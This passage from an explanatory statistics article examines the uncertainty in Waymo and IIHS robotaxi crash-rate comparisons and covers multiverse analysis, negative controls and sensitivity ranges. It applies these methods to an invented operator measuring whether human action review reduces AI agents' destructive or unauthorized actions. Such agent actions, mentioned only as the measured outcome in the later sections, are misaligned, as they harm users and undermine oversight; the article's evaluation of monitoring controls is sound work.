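Treating the human crash rate as known has little effect on the width of the interval, because nearly all the chance variation comes from the smaller count. Waymo, for example, had 34 airbag crashes in 71.1 million miles. With that count, once the benchmark covers more than 100 million human miles, adding billions more barely changes the interval.

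Waymo reports a 100% reduction in serious-injury crashes in three cities where it had none. That figure is less certain in some of these cities than in others, and the rule of three can be used to estimate by how much.

| City | Miles (millions) | Serious crashes expected at the human rate | Upper limit on the ratio to the human rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles | 67.1 | 10.1 | 0.30 |
| Austin | 21.1 | 3.6 | 0.84 |
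| Atlanta | 8.6 | 1.9 | 1.58 |

The Los Angeles record is good evidence of a large reduction, but the Atlanta record on its own is compatible with a rate 58% above the human rate. Waymo says it hasn't driven enough miles to compare deaths separately.

Waymo's data compares a whole system with human drivers, so even a perfect version of this comparison wouldn't measure the effect of any one safety feature. The reduction could come from the sensors, cautious speeds, remote assistance, newer cars or a combination of these. PARTS compared cars with and without automatic braking, but Waymo's data has no such comparison for any component.

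### An outside study of the same cars

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research organization funded by car insurers, published its own comparison in *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026). The study covered about 50 million driverless Waymo miles from 2021 to 2024. It counted 64 crashes, or 1.28 per million miles, compared with 4.06 per million for human drivers in the same urban areas. The ratio of the two rates is 0.32, with a 95% interval of 0.25 to 0.40.

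Companies had to report almost any contact, while people often don't report minor crashes to the police. Teoh and colleagues therefore read the incident descriptions and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each one. They included the uncertain cases. This table shows how much the ratio depends on that decision.

| Waymo incidents included | Number | Ratio to the human rate |
|---|---|---|
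| Only those they judged clearly reportable | 25 | 0.12 |
| Clearly or possibly reportable (published result) | 64 | 0.32 |
| Every incident in the final sample | 372 | 1.83 |

The last row compares trivial contacts with police-reported crashes, so the comparison is unfair. But even the first two rows differ by more than the width of the published interval, which accounts only for chance.

Teoh and colleagues consider their method conservative, partly because only 68% of the incidents they judged reportable, and 42% of those they judged possibly reportable, had recorded police involvement. However, so did 16% of the much larger group they judged not reportable. Across all companies, about 180 incidents had recorded police involvement, compared with the 159 they counted as clearly or possibly reportable. If the same proportion held for Waymo's driverless cars, the ratio would rise from 0.32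 to 0.36, and the conclusion would still hold.

The choice of human benchmark is a larger problem in San Francisco. Waymo puts the human rate of injury crashes there at 6.71 per million miles, and Teoh and colleagues put it at 1.27. Waymo's correction for unreported crashes accounts for a factor of about 1.5 in that difference. Much of the rest probably comes from geography, because Teoh and colleagues used the whole urban area, including Oakland, while Waymo gives more weight to the parts of the city where its cars drive most. Waymo reports that its cars have 90% fewer injury crashes than human drivers. The rates from Teoh and colleagues imply 76% fewer, and for crashes of all severities Teoh and colleagues found 35% fewer.

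In Austin, the cars' estimated crash rate was 3% higher than that of human drivers. This estimate is based on two crashes, and an exact interval for the ratio of the two rates runs from 0.13 to 3.7, so it provides almost no information about how safe the cars are there.

### Criticisms and replies

Streetsblog's *Waymo Surpasses The Way-Too-Low Human Driver Safety Bar* (2026) objects that the average human driver is too low a standard because the average includes people who are drunk or distracted, as Teoh and colleagues also point out. Waymo replies that it is measuring the change from current conditions, and that nobody records how many miles sober, attentive people drive. If such drivers had half the average rate of injury crashes, Waymo's 82% reduction would be 64% compared with them.

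Others would prefer a comparison with professional drivers. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) compared driverless cars in San Francisco with human ride-hail drivers. Waymo says that no public data on such drivers cover a wide range of crash outcomes. It also cites an insurance claims study, conducted with the reinsurer Swiss Re, that used newer cars as a second benchmark. Waymo had 92% fewer bodily injury claims than human drivers overall and 90% fewer than drivers of cars from model years 2018 to 2021, so newer cars explain little of the difference.

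Empty cars are another concern, because they leave fewer people to injure. Of the 64 Waymo vehicles in the crashes Teoh and colleagues studied, 31 had nobody inside. Waymo answers that its airbags deploy whether or not anyone is in the car, and that crashes in which an airbag deployed fell by about as much as crashes with injuries. This is a good reply, but it doesn't show how much of the reduction in injuries comes from empty seats.

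The result may not apply to all driving conditions. Analysts caution that the cars drive only on pre-mapped urban roads (Quartz, 2026). Waymo notes that the cities where it operates have no appreciable snowfall and that its benchmarks can't adjust for time of day. IIHS president David Harkey said the cars are safer than human drivers "on a limited scale" (IIHS, *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people*, 2026).

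Outsiders also depend on Waymo for its mileage data. Waymo is the only major robotaxi operator that voluntarily publishes driverless miles, according to Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* (2026). *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) doesn't need mileage because it compares the mix of crash types. Its results point in the same direction as Waymo's, but this method can't show whether the overall crash rate fell.

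### The RAVE checklist

*RAVE Checklist* (Scanlon, Teoh and colleagues, 2024) gives recommendations for studies like these, which it calls Retrospective Automated Vehicle Evaluation (RAVE). The checklist grew out of a working group of academics, insurers and companies, and its authors include staff of Waymo, IIHS and Cruise. Two of the three IIHS researchers helped write it, so their study follows some of the same principles as Waymo's analysis, though the two are independent.

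Several of its recommendations deal with errors that an interval doesn't show:

- **Reconcile the reporting rules.** Human and automated crashes must meet the same definition. Teoh and colleagues did this by reading descriptions, while Waymo adjusts the human rate for unreported injuries.
- **Match the crashes to the miles.** *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) summarizes this as accounting for geography, road type, operating conditions and the situations in which the system is designed to drive. The two San Francisco benchmarks show how much it can matter.
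- **Be conservative about doubtful cases.** Teoh and colleagues cite the checklist when they explain why they counted possibly reportable crashes against Waymo.
- **Report crashes per mile, not miles per crash.** Going from 750,000 to 1 million miles per crash and going from 250,000 to 500,000 both add 250,000 miles. The first change prevents 25% of crashes and the second prevents 50%. Miles per crash also has no finite value when there are no crashes.

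The reported interval also doesn't reflect errors from mismatched units. In 2022, the United States had 1.9 police-reported crashes per million miles but 3.3 crashed vehicles, because most crashes involve more than one vehicle. Waymo counts its own crashed vehicles, so comparing its rate with the national crash rate would make Waymo look about 1.8 times as dangerous as it is.

### Reporting what the interval omits

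Analysts can separately report four kinds of error that the interval leaves out.

To show the effect of model choice, an analyst can list every defensible analysis, run them all and report the full range of results. Researchers call this a multiverse analysis or a specification curve. Suppose the invented operator has two reasonable definitions of failure, three ways to group tasks by risk and four ways to handle abandoned tasks. That makes 24 analyses, and their ratios might run from 0.44 to 0.61. The crude comparison, which gave a ratio of 1.06, doesn't belong on the list because the operator knows it is confounded.

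The 24 results reuse the same data, so the share that reach significance isn't a probability that the feature works. The range also can't reveal an error that all the analyses share. Reporting the range avoids the loss of coverage that comes from choosing one analysis by its result, and the range can include results from different random seeds. *Comparison of Waymo rider-only crash data to human benchmarks*, an earlier study of 7.1 million miles by Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, did something similar on a small scale. For crashes with any damage or injury, three of six comparisons showed a significant reduction, and the study advised caution about that outcome.

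For unmeasured confounding, a sensitivity range is easier to interpret than an E-value. The analyst assumes a plausible strength for the confounder and reports how far it could move the result. By the formula for the largest possible bias, a confounder that is twice as common in one group and doubles the failure rate can shift a ratio by a factor of at most 1.33. The action-review ratio of 0.50 could then be anything from 0.38 to 0.67. The upper end of the clustered interval would rise from 0.83 to 1.10, so the operator could no longer rule out that review has no effect.

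Varying a doubtful correction to the counts shows how much the result depends on it. Waymo assumes that 32% of human injury crashes go unreported, and gives no interval for that figure because the figure combines several sources. Waymo's estimated reduction is 82%, but it would be 74% if people reported every injury crash and 87% if they reported only half. This range is wider than the interval for chance, 79% to 85%.

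The count of serious injuries may also be incomplete. Waymo classifies these injuries from police reports and marks a case as unknown if it can't get the report before publication. If three of the unknown cases were serious, the count would double and the reduction would fall from 95% to 90%.

Miscounting that affects many kinds of outcome can show up in negative controls. Martijn Schuemie and colleagues developed a way to use them to recalibrate intervals in studies of drug safety. For action review, it would work like this:

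1. List outcomes that review can't change, such as a task that stops because of an expired password or a lost connection.
2. Estimate the ratio for each outcome with the same method as for failures. The true ratio is 1 in every case, so any consistent departure from 1 is bias.
3. Calculate the average bias and how much it varies between outcomes beyond what chance would produce.
4. Subtract the average from the logarithm of the main estimate, and add the extra variation to its variance.

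Suppose 30 controls have an average ratio of 0.95, and the bias in the logarithm has a standard deviation of 0.15. The calibrated estimate is 0.50 / 0.95 = 0.53. Adding the bias to the clustered standard error of 0.257 gives a standard error of √(0.257² + 0.15²) = 0.298 for the logarithm, so the interval is 0.29 to 0.94 instead of 0.30 to 0.83.

This assumes that the bias in the controls resembles the bias in the real outcome. Expired passwords will show whether the operator logs reviewed tasks more thoroughly, but not whether a reviewer notices more of the dangerous commands or whether reviewed tasks are riskier, because neither affects passwords. An operator needs some controls that share the suspected source of bias, and these may be hard to find.

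Finally, the reported uncertainty doesn't cover changes in model version. An interval for last year's system may not apply to this year's, so each estimate needs dates and versions. Waymo's reported reduction in serious-injury crashes has risen from 85% in January 2025 to 92% at 170 million miles, 94% by March 2026 (Waymo, 2026), and 95% by June. These figures are cumulative, so they change slowly even if a new release performs much worse. If a new release drove 10 million miles and had serious crashes at the human rate, it would add about two crashes and lower the total reduction only from 95% to 92%.

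Waymo pools miles across software releases because splitting them reduces statistical power, and it says it evaluates each release separately before deployment. In Teoh and colleagues' data, for example, Waymo's crash rate fell from 16 crashes in 9.1 million miles in 2023 to 47 in 40.0 million in 2024. The ratio between the two rates is 0.67, with a 95% interval of 0.38 to 1.18, so even two full years of driving don't show whether the cars improved. Publishing both a cumulative estimate and one for the most recent period would let readers see a large deterioration without mistaking ordinary variation for progress.

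### A model results paragraph

The invented operator could report its result as follows. The dates, the deployments and the sensitivity results are invented too.

> We estimated the failure rate if all 200,000 tasks had action review, divided by the rate if none had it. A failure is a destructive or unauthorized action, confirmed by a person who couldn't see whether review was on. From January to June 2026, under one model version, we recorded 170 failures in 100,000 reviewed tasks and 160 in 100,000 unreviewed tasks, across 200 deployments. Before anyone examined the failures, we registered a plan to compare tasks within high-risk and low-risk work and weight the two equally. The standardized rates were 1.25 failures per 1,000 tasks with review and 2.5 without it, a difference of 1.25 (95% interval 0.25 to 2.25). The rate ratio was 0.50 (0.30 to 0.83). Both intervals allow for clustering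 by deployment. Across 24 defensible analyses, the ratio ranged from 0.44 to 0.61. Calibration with 30 negative controls gave 0.53 (0.29 to 0.94). A hidden confounder that was twice as common among unreviewed tasks and doubled the failure rate could raise our main estimate to 0.67 and its upper limit to 1.10, so we can't rule out that review has no effect. We have not tested whether the result holds for later model versions.
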